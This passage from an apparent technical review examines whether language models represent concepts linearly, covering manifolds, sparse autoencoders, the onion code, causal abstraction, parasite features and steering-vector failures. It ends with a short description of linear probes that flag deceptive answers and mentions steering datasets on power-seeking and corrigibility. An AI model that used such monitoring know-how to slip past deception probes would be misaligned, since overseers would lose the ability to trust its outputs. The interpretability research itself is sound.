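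The theory also explains why linear probes work on curves. A weighted sum of sines and cosines can approximate a straight line, so a probe can recover the year from a rippled curve. With r axes, the probe's squared error is roughly proportional to 1/r. Once r reaches the number of training examples, the probe fits them perfectly, but its error rises sharply on years outside the training data. Both the linear and curved accounts therefore predict that probes for dates or latitudes will succeed.

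Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on how often pairs of months appear together and still recovered the months (excluding "May") in the right order around a circle. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carry the same information. Number words could not replace these seasonal words.

Finding a curved representation does not show that the model uses the curve. The months also form a circle in a word-embedding model, which is just a table of vectors with no layers that could add four months to August. The same circle in a language model may be a by-product of word statistics that no later layer uses. The interventions on numbers and line lengths are much better evidence of use, because they changed the models' outputs as the proposed curves predicted.

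### Sparse autoencoders on manifolds

Sparse autoencoders work with straight directions, so they might fail on curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of directions serves as coordinates for the whole manifold. In shattering, each region of the manifold has its own direction. In dilution, many directions overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

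They first made artificial data from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoder captured the manifolds most compactly when it used about four directions at a time. With fewer, it broke them into pieces, and with many more, it spread each one across too many directions.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. These autoencoders needed far more directions to represent a manifold than it had dimensions, an effect called dilution. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade.

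The labels that researchers give to single features can then be misleading. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a manifold of words that roughly rhyme with "door". The features that reconstruct it include ones labeled "words beginning with 'Hor'" and "human evolutionary history", and none of the labels refers to rhyme.

Dilution is partly a limitation of autoencoders. An autoencoder can only add its directions, not subtract them, so two directions can reach only the wedge between them. A circle around the origin therefore needs at least three directions, with different pairs covering different parts of the circle. Studies also differ on how stable the features are. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the line-length curve in nearly the same way, whereas Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts naturally lead to unstable features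 across training runs.

Bhalla and colleagues recovered some manifolds afterwards by grouping features according to when they were active. These included manifolds for temperature and colours, and a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the angle between their directions, the method first used to find the weekday circle, did not separate the known manifolds. The researchers regard grouping by activity as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

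### Is a sum of manifolds still linear?

Bhalla and colleagues model activations as a sum in which each active concept contributes one point from its own manifold. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary additive version. They don't claim that real networks satisfy the model.

Whether allowing curved representations revises the linear claim or rejects it depends on what happens to the vector when a concept gets stronger. Modell and colleagues keep strength separate from value. A hotter temperature may turn the vector, but a stronger presence of the same temperature only makes it longer. This revision fits Olah's definition of linearity because features still add and scale. The more general form from Bhalla and colleagues also allows manifolds on which the vector turns as the concept gets stronger. This rejects part of the linear claim, since concepts still add to one another but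 each one no longer has to scale.

Both forms can still fail, because in each of them one concept's contribution cannot depend on another's value. The sum of the curves for mean and standard deviation failed in this way. But if researchers merge the two into a single concept called "belief", the failure disappears, and if they merge every concept into one, any set of activations is a sum with one term. The dimension argument applies here too, so a sum of manifolds is testable only if researchers first fix the concepts and their dimensions, then predict activations for combinations they did not use in the fit.

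## A recurrent network that stores order by magnitude

In Olah's definition of linearity, a longer vector means more of the same feature. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks in which the length of a token's vector instead marks the token's position in a sequence. The vector's direction is the same at every position. They call this an onion representation because the network reads the sequence back by peeling it off layer by layer.

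### The repeat task

The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. They were gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network than the transformer. A GRU reads one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector h, the state, which it updates by the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + zₜ·uₜ.

Here uₜ is new content that depends on the current token, and the gate zₜ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of it enters h. Each number in h has its own gate. After the last token, h has to contain the whole sequence. As the network repeats the sequence, it receives each token it produces as its next input, and the onion code depends on this feedback.

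### Two tokens at two scales

Suppose there are only two tokens, with the vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The network adds the first token's vector at full length and the second token's at 0.4 of its length:

| Sequence | State | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|
| a a | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 |
| a b | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| b a | (0.4, 1) | −0.6 |
| b b | (0, 1.4) | −1.4 |

To repeat "a b", the network first outputs a, the token with the larger number. It then subtracts a's vector, leaving (0, 0.4), and outputs b. A third token would enter at 0.16, a fourth at 0.064, and so on. All later tokens together add up to less than 0.67, so they can't outweigh the first even if they are all the same token. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network with this fixed factor of 0.4, and all five copies they trained repeated their test sequences perfectly.

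The four states lie on a straight line, so a linear probe can use only the difference in the last column. A threshold at zero perfectly separates the two values of the first token. But the second token alternates along the line (a, b, a, b), so no threshold classifies it correctly in more than three of the four cases.

Even the first token has no subspace of its own. Changing it from a to b moves the state by (−1, 1), and changing the second token moves it in the same direction, by (−0.4, 0.4). Suppose a researcher tries to copy only the first token from one sequence into another by swapping the part of the state that lies along some line. The swap moves the difference in the last column a fraction k of the way from the receiving sequence's value to the other's, and k depends only on the angle of the line. Copying the first token of "b a" into "a a" should give "b a", so the difference has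 to fall from 1.4 to below zero, which requires k to be above 0.7. Copying the first token of "a b" into "a a" should change nothing. The network would repeat "a b" if the difference fell below 1, so it has to stay above 1, which requires k to be below 0.5. No line meets both conditions, and swapping the whole plane copies both tokens.

### Two rejected hypotheses and a third

Csordás and colleagues expected to find a linear subspace for each position. They searched using a version of distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the state that makes some coordinates correspond to a chosen variable. They then replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence, and counted the replacement as a success only if the network repeated exactly the intended mixture of the two sequences. The replacement failed for the smaller networks. They then hypothesised a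 subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, which would let the network look up what follows the token it has just produced. This hypothesis failed for the two smallest sizes.

They then looked at the gates. In a network with 1,024 numbers in its state, different groups of gates closed abruptly at different positions, so each group preserved a different token. In a network with 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested that each new token entered on a smaller scale. To test this, they learned one vector E for each token and a scale s for each position j, and replaced a token by the edit

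h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E(new) − E(old)),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The scale changes mainly exponentially with j, at a rate that can differ between entries. These are the results in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

| Size of state | Sequences repeated correctly | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
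| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Only the onion edit works at the two smallest sizes, while networks of size 512 or more have a subspace for each position. The paper's introduction also lists size 128 among those with these subspaces, but the 1 per cent accuracy at that size does not support this.

The onion edit also works on the largest networks, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates of large networks also close in sequence, and that a separate scale for each entry can imitate this. The evidence that the small networks use an onion code is that the onion edit works on them and the linear swaps fail.

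Greater flexibility does not explain the difference. At size 64, the onion edit has 2,176 adjustable numbers, and the rotation alone has 2,016. When the researchers fixed the scale so that it could no longer change exponentially, the edit's accuracy fell to 21 per cent.

The linear search might also have failed because it works badly on small states. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks that received no feedback while repeating. At size 64, swapping pair subspaces in these networks succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe recovered 89 per cent of the sequences, compared with 1 per cent in the ordinary networks. So 64 dimensions are enough for a linear code, and the search can find one. This check is not available at size 48, because the networks without feedback did not learn the task well.

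A non-linear probe without feedback did hardly better on the onion code, recovering 4 per cent of the sequences. A recurrent probe with feedback, which removes each token before it reads the next, recovered 98 per cent. The onion code needs this kind of decoder, unlike the disc colours in the Othello network.

### What the onion code refutes

The onion code refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about neural networks in general. The hypothesis fails even with Smith's qualification, "or the vast majority", because the tokens and their positions are nearly everything these networks have to represent. Lee and colleagues rightly treat the result as evidence against only the strong hypothesis.

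The additive version of the claim survives in a narrow sense if "a in second place" counts as a feature that is either present or absent. That feature contributes the fixed vector (0.4, 0), and the state in the example is a sum of such vectors. But multiplying this vector by 2.5 gives "a in first place", which is a different feature, whereas Olah's definition requires a larger multiple to represent a stronger presence of the same feature.

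Another option is one feature per token, with a strength that encodes all the token's positions. If the token "a" is in first and third place, its feature has a strength of 1.16. A linear probe can recover this number as long as the tokens' vectors are linearly independent, but converting 1.16 into "first and third" still takes a non-linear step. This is an example of the "more exotic features" that Elhage and colleagues mentioned.

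The onion code is also a special case, where each position's vector is a single number, of the tensor product that Zhang and McCoy proposed. Linear probes can separate positions if their vectors are linearly independent, but no two single numbers are linearly independent.

The result does not settle whether large transformers use similar codes. A GRU must store the whole sequence in one state, but a transformer's attention heads can read the activation of each earlier token. An onion code also gives access to the tokens only in order or in reverse order, so it is no use as a general memory. Csordás and colleagues point out that language models store many features in comparatively few dimensions, which could favour similar codes, but they did not test any transformers. Their larger networks had enough room for linear codes and developed them.

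### Matching any network to any algorithm

Csordás and colleagues found the onion code from clues in the network's gates. Such clues are harder to find in a large language model, so a researcher might instead train a flexible non-linear map to find a variable wherever it is. The usual framework for this is causal abstraction. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable and looks for a reversible map from the network's activations to new coordinates, one or more of which should serve as that variable. To test the map, the researcher swaps these coordinates between two inputs, maps the result back to activations, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Distributed alignment search is the version in which the map is a rotation.

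Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty if any reversible map is allowed. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- different inputs always give different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it;
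- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The proof relies on maps that perform the algorithm's computation themselves. Since every input has its own activation, a map can in effect identify the input from its activation, compute the intermediate variable and write it into a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map only has to return an activation that produces the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. The non-linear probes for Othello colours had a milder form of this problem.

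The theorem doesn't show that anyone can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. One task was to decide whether two vectors are equal, whether two others are, and whether the two answers agree. With rotations, the match between a small network and the obvious two-step algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which would normally count as evidence about where the network stores the two comparisons. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map was right over 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

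In the second task, the model has to name the person who receives an object. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is Juana. The algorithm's intermediate variable records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

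Linear maps gave more sensible results. On the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say this may make the linear hypothesis more appealing, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. They call the remaining problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss variables that the network stores in another form, and an unrestricted map can find variables that aren't there.

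### Success on new cases

Two of their own results suggest a solution. In the vector task, no map they trained matched the network to an algorithm that first copies one of the vectors. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. In the name task, the non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences.

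Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a philosophical reason to care about new cases. They accept that even a contrived map shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher control over the output, but they deny that every such match explains much. For example, a child might be able to tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. The two-step algorithm is a good explanation of this only if it predicts that the child will also succeed with arrows. Likewise, a map that works only for the names in its training data describes those data better than it describes the model. Geiger and colleagues don't require maps to be linear, and they expect some systems to need nonlinear ones.

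### Linear maps can mislead too

Even a linear map can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that registers the subject's gender and that no later layer reads. Suppose its value is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". A second number, which is −1 for both subjects, makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. The two activations are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). If a researcher replaces the component of "the man" along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of "the woman", the activation changes by (2, 2) to (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the model gives "the woman" a plural verb, when it actually gives a singular one.

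They proved that one can find such "parasite features" with a linear map whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found parasite features in practice, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the subject's gender control the number of the verb.

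The more worrying example is the carried one in two-digit addition, because researchers had proposed it as a genuine variable. A map of this kind made Llama-3.1-8B change the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But removing the two dimensions the map had identified lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1. This makes it likely that Llama doesn't use those dimensions, but doesn't prove it, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

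### Criteria for a non-linear counterexample

A convincing counterexample in a language model would therefore have to meet several conditions:

- The model can do the task, and the researchers specify the variable and its effect on the output beforehand.
- The best linear maps of a stated dimension fail, and the same search succeeds on a comparable model that stores the variable linearly.
- The non-linear map has a definite form, with few adjustable numbers for the amount of data.
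- Maps of the same form fail on models with random weights.
- The map works for values or combinations that were absent from its training data.
- Removing what the map has found makes the model worse at the task.

The onion code does well on the first three. Csordás and colleagues tested their edits on new sequences, but every token had occurred in every position during training. A stricter test would leave one combination out of training, such as a particular token in fifth place. The researchers should then be able to construct the edit for it from the token's vector and the scale for fifth place, both learned from other combinations. They also did not report whether onion edits fail on untrained networks.

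### The search in language models

Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear representation "in a pretrained large language model". The statement still appears in a version of their paper that cites work from 2026. They knew about the onion code, but it comes from small networks trained on one artificial task. They counted the circular representation of weekdays as a two-dimensional linear representation.

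Later in 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues wrote that the representations in these models "may exceed" the linear hypothesis. They cite three studies from that year, but none is a clear counterexample by the criteria above. Wurgaft and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues studied curves that fit into small linear subspaces, and Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a linear method, to locate the sums behind Llama's calendar answers. The beliefs about normal distributions in Llama-3.2 come closer to a counterexample, but they may prove additive with a different choice of features. Other work from 2026 may contain a better case.

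The lack of known examples is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most researchers search only with linear maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) gives the usual reason for this, which is that a match proves less if the map is non-linear.

One team tried non-linear methods in a 2025 competition on locating variables in language models. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the average accuracy of swapping a city's country in Llama-3.1 rose from 58 per cent with the standard linear method to 70 per cent, with similar gains for its continent and language. However, a much simpler variant did equally well, and the team used the more complex non-linear part only while training the map. The gain may therefore come from better training of a linear map. Arad and colleagues also warn that such methods can find features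 that are not in the model.

The carried one in two-digit addition is perhaps the most interesting open case. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, yet in the competition's results neither the standard linear method nor the team's simpler variant got more than 65 per cent of the swaps right at any layer. The model may store the carried one non-linearly, a possibility Sutter and colleagues allow in their 2026 study, or it may have no such variable. Llama represents numbers partly on circles with periods such as 10 and 100, and could perhaps find the tens digit from these without computing whether to carry. In that case, the failed swaps would refute the proposed algorithm but not the linear hypothesis.

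## Steering vectors that fail

A steering vector can make a behaviour more likely on average and still make it less likely for a third of the inputs. Whether such a failure counts against linear representation depends on what the intervention version predicts. If a fixed vector v controls the concept, and the concept scales as Olah's definition of linearity requires, adding c·v to the activations should have three effects:

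- Doubling c roughly doubles the change in the concept.
- The change has the same sign and a similar size in every context.
- Unrelated concepts stay as they were.

At the final layer, every vector meets the first two conditions for the log-odds of two words, because those log-odds are a linear function of the embedding vector. The predictions can therefore fail only in earlier layers, where researchers usually steer. Even there, short vectors are a weak test. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a function can look linear over a small enough range without being linear overall. Longer vectors and unfamiliar prompts make a better test.

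### Averaging the differences

The main reliability studies use a method that Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023. They start from multiple-choice questions about a behaviour, such as preferring small immediate rewards. One question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once with the matching answer "B" appended and once with "A", and records the activation at the answer letter in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

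v = (1/n) · Σ [a(xᵢ, matching answer) − a(xᵢ, other answer)].

To steer the model on a new question, the researcher adds c·v to its activation at the same layer.

Each difference in activations also includes the difference between the answer letters, A and B. Suppose the first number in an activation represents the behaviour and the second represents the letter. A question whose matching answer is B might give the difference (1, 3), and one whose matching answer is A might give (1, −3). If A and B are the matching answer equally often, the average is (1, 0) and the letter cancels out, so researchers randomise which letter labels the matching answer.

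### A third of inputs move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested such vectors on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they varied c from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the matching answer. A negative slope means increasing c tends to make the matching answer less likely. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

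A vector unrelated to the behaviour would do about as badly. For example, a vector that only made the model favour "A" would steer it away from the behaviour on half of the questions, because "A" is the matching answer in only half of them. Tan and colleagues found such biases even though they had balanced the letters. The vector for one corrigibility dataset (on accepting correction) worked better when the matching answer was "B", and the vector for a self-awareness dataset worked better when it was "A". These biases explained much of the variation between questions in many datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

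Braun examined 36 of these datasets in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 questions to compute each vector and 500 others to test it. The vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. In the six most steerable datasets, the vectors multiplied the odds of the matching answer by roughly 8 to 23 on average, but still had the opposite effect on between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of questions. The prediction that a vector has a similar effect in every context is clearly false for these vectors.

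Better training prompts did not help. Braun tried seven kinds, some with instructions or worked examples, and each kind produced steering that moved between 29 and 43 per cent of questions the wrong way. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors tended to succeed on the same datasets. Braun concludes that the failures come from how the model represents the behaviour. However, all seven vectors were applied at layer 13 with the same strength, c = 1, so the wrong layer or strength could also explain why they failed on the same datasets.

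The vectors carry over to new prompts fairly well. When Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour, steering usually still worked on the datasets where it had worked before, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effects were weaker on average, particularly when the instructions had changed the model's unsteered answers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a more serious problem for function vectors, which make a model perform a task it has inferred from examples. For the same concept, the vector extracted from open-ended questions was nearly orthogonal to the one extracted from multiple-choice questions.

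### Can geometry predict the failures?

Braun found that steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for matching and other answers overlapped less along the steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average of all the differences in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset have equal length, their mean cosine with that average is one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least.

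Agreement can be low even when a behaviour has a good linear representation, but Braun takes low agreement as a sign that it has none. In the example with the letters, the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) each have a cosine of only 0.32 with their average, although the behaviour always contributes (1, 0). *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) similarly treats each activation difference as a linear combination of several overlapping concepts, so the effect of steering varies between samples even though the concepts are linear.

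High agreement isn't sufficient for reliable steering either. When Braun used instructions and left out the answer letter, ten pairs of prompts gave nearly the same vector as the full dataset, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in most cases. These vectors steered no more reliably than the others.

Braun also found that a linear classifier could fully separate the two kinds of activation in a dataset where they overlapped along the steering vector. This doesn't show that the behaviour is linearly readable but not steerable, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifier. Those activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a linear classifier can usually separate a set of points smaller than the number of dimensions, however the points are labelled. To show that the behaviour is readable, the classifier would have to be tested on activations from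 new questions.

### Changes in other concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) observes that most steering studies change one concept at a time. Such studies can't show whether a model's concepts are independent. *SteeringControl* (2025) measured the side effects of five popular methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. How well steering worked depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, and poor combinations severely disturbed other behaviours. These side effects refute the third prediction for the vectors that caused them. But they don't refute the intervention version if another method changes the same behaviour in the same model with few side effects, because that version requires only one suitable vector.

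A steering vector can also appear to change the target concept because of a side effect. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that steering may only shift how often a model gives each label, creating a false impression of better reasoning or safety. For example, a vector that makes the model say "No" more often would seem to reduce power-seeking if "No" were usually the harmless answer.

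### Straight and curved paths

If straight vectors fail because the activations lie on a curve, a curved path should work better. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small models. The method maps an activation to new coordinates that can depend on products of up to three of its numbers. It takes a straight step there, from the average of one class towards the average of the other, and maps the result back to an activation. The straight step becomes a curve in the original coordinates. The researchers compared this method with the ordinary difference-in-means vector.

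The table gives the largest rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, and the rise in a judge model's score out of 100 for open-ended answers.

| Target | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiple choice* | | | | |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
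| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| *Open-ended* | | | | |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved path did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight open-ended ones, with one tie. Its large gains in Phi are hard to interpret. Straight steering barely worked there on multiple-choice questions, yet the same kind of vector made the model much ruder and more excited, so the strength or the layer may have been wrong. The curved method also moves different activations by different distances, so a fair comparison would match the distances as well as the directions.

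Raval and colleagues offer separate evidence of curvature. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations, then divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. They take ratios well above 1 as a rejection of the linear hypothesis. But their formula uses the straight-line distance between the compressed codes, so a perfectly flat surface would give a ratio of 3 if the autoencoder tripled all distances when it turned codes back into activations. Even a real curve wouldn't refute the hypothesis by itself, since the curves for weekdays and for beliefs about normal distributions lie in small linear subspaces.

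### 950 concepts and a sparse autoencoder

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tests steering vectors themselves instead of their effects. Shukla argues that if a vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the one for that concept more often than chance. Shukla took 950 concepts from two benchmarks and applied four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

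The percentage of concepts recovered is more informative than the significance test. If the autoencoder has 16,000 features, a random list of 20 has a 0.125 per cent chance of containing the right one, so about one of the 950 concepts would be recovered by chance. Recovering six would then have been significant, even after correcting for 20 tests, but with 944 failures it would hardly have supported the hypothesis.

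The low recovery rate refutes a combination of assumptions:

- The model has a direction for the concept.
- The steering method finds that direction.
- The autoencoder has a feature for the same concept, and the researcher has identified it correctly.
- The decomposition ranks that feature highly whenever the vector contains it.

Recovery would be close to zero if any one of these were generally false, so the result can't show whether the problem is in the model, the steering vector or the autoencoder.

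There is good reason to doubt the last assumption. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) compared the decomposition of a corrigibility vector in the same model with that of a vector of zeros. Four of the top five features were the same. The first, feature 4888, scored 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zero vector.

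The cause is a constant that the autoencoder adds to each feature's score before setting negative scores to zero. Ordinary activations share a large component that points away from feature 4888. A constant of about 86 cancels this component, so the feature is normally close to zero. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, but the autoencoder still adds the constant. Lengthening the steering vector doesn't restore the shared component.

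Autoencoders also can't give features negative scores. Of the features active on positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative ones, so the steering vector has to reduce them. The autoencoder gives such features a score of zero, or gives a positive score to another feature that points the opposite way. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the scores.

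If Shukla's test passes vectors through the autoencoder in the usual way, the constant that the autoencoder adds may make it return similar features whatever the vectors contain. This could partly explain why formatting and syntax features dominated for some methods. It does not explain why the vectors with the largest effects, which Shukla trained by gradient descent, were nearly orthogonal to the matching features, because measuring an angle does not involve the constant.

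A few controls would separate the possibilities. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes a way to check, without using the encoder, whether a small set of features from an autoencoder's dictionary can approximate a given vector. Shukla's procedure could also start from the matching feature's own vector. If it fails to recover that feature, the decomposition is at fault. If adding this vector to the activations produces the concept in the output, a suitable direction exists and the four steering methods missed it. If the first two tests find no fault but adding the vector has no effect, the autoencoder may have learned the wrong feature. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) notes that ordinary autoencoders may not be guaranteed to find the true concepts.

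### Other reasons for a failed steer

Before testing any of the explanations below, a researcher should copy the whole activation from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't. If this has no effect, the model probably doesn't carry the relevant information at that layer and token, and a failed vector there says little about linearity. If copying works but the vector fails, several explanations remain:

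| Explanation | Control | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly estimated direction | Compute the vector from separate samples and from differently worded, closely matched pairs | The vectors agree, and all of them fail |
| Wrong layer, token or strength | Choose all three on one set of prompts and test them on another | The best settings still fail |
| Activation outside the normal range | Use shorter steps, and compare with real activations that have the same value of the concept | Steering fails even when the activation stays close to real ones |
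| Later layers compensate | Track the concept through the later layers, then hold their response at its unsteered value | Holding the response fixed doesn't restore the effect |
| Concept of several dimensions | Swap subspaces of increasing size, with random subspaces as a baseline | Larger subspaces do no better than a single direction |

Too small a sample of questions can't explain most of Braun's failures, because in most datasets the vectors from 150 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those from 500. Removing a systematic bias requires matched pairs, not just more data. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) used pairs like Paris and Tokyo, random directions as a baseline, and separate data for choosing the layer. With these controls, an apparent trend with model scale disappeared.

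A common cause of failed steering is using the wrong layer or token. According to *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), hundreds of concepts that seemed impossible to steer became steerable after slight changes to the tokens and layers used to extract the vectors. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a readable direction that failed to steer at the last token of layer 18. It lists testing layers 14 to 22 and steering at all tokens as the next steps. Until someone tries these, the result shows only that steering failed at that layer and token.

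It is harder to define when an activation is outside the normal range. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that, under practical assumptions, steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. But finite prompts can reach only a countable set of points in a continuous space, so almost any steering vector moves the activation off that set, even a short vector that works well. A useful definition would depend on how far the steered activation is from real ones and whether later layers respond differently there.

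A single steering vector can fail even if the subspace version of the claim is true, because the concept may have several dimensions. Researchers still dispute whether refusal is such a concept.

### Steering without the model's own direction

Successful steering is also ambiguous, because it can work through a direction the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the third number in an activation is zero on all real text, but the next layer would add any nonzero value there to the log-odds of French. Adding (0, 0, 5) would then make the model write French. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a subspace between prompts can work through a similar dormant pathway, though other researchers dispute their interpretation of one case. To test whether the model uses a direction, one can check whether activations along it vary with the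 concept on ordinary text, then remove that variation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) starts from the matrix J of the output's derivatives with respect to the activations. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the output by approximately Jv. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect, so we can't tell from the output which of them the model uses. Whether such a v₀ exists depends on the model, but in practice a v₀ with a negligible effect would make the two vectors just as hard to distinguish.

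Their experiments are less convincing than this argument. They compared two vectors for each of five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and counted the effects as equivalent if the average scores differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. By this standard, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 were equivalent. If the effect of steering is roughly linear, vectors that point in largely opposite directions should not both make a text more positive. The simplest explanation is that neither vector had much effect. They could check this by comparing the results with unsteered text and with text steered by the reversed vectors.

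A steering vector may also have too large an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares swapping a learned direction between two prompts with copying the whole activation. Suppose the two activations differ by (3, 2), and later layers add the first component to the log-odds of an answer and subtract the second. Copying both components changes the log-odds by 3 − 2 = 1, while copying only the first changes them by 3. Swapping one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole activation if the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way.

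In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned by distributed alignment search changed the answer about a movie review three times as much as copying the whole final activation did. The direction was trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same at the final layer in fourteen models. Shukla's gradient-trained vectors may have large effects because they were trained with a similar objective. If so, the size of those effects is not evidence that the vectors are the model's own directions for the concepts.

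## Which alignment tools depend on which version

A researcher can detect a concept without being able to change it, so the failures of steering vectors matter less to a tool that only reads activations. Other alignment tools that list a model's features, erase concepts or locate variables don't all need the same version of the hypothesis.

### Probes for deception

A monitoring probe is a classifier that developers run on a model's activations to flag things such as deceptive answers or harmful requests. A linear probe computes wᵀh + b for the activation h and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold. It requires only that the measurement version hold for the one concept it detects, on the data it is used on. It could work even if adding w to the activations had no effect, or if most of the model's other features were non-linear.

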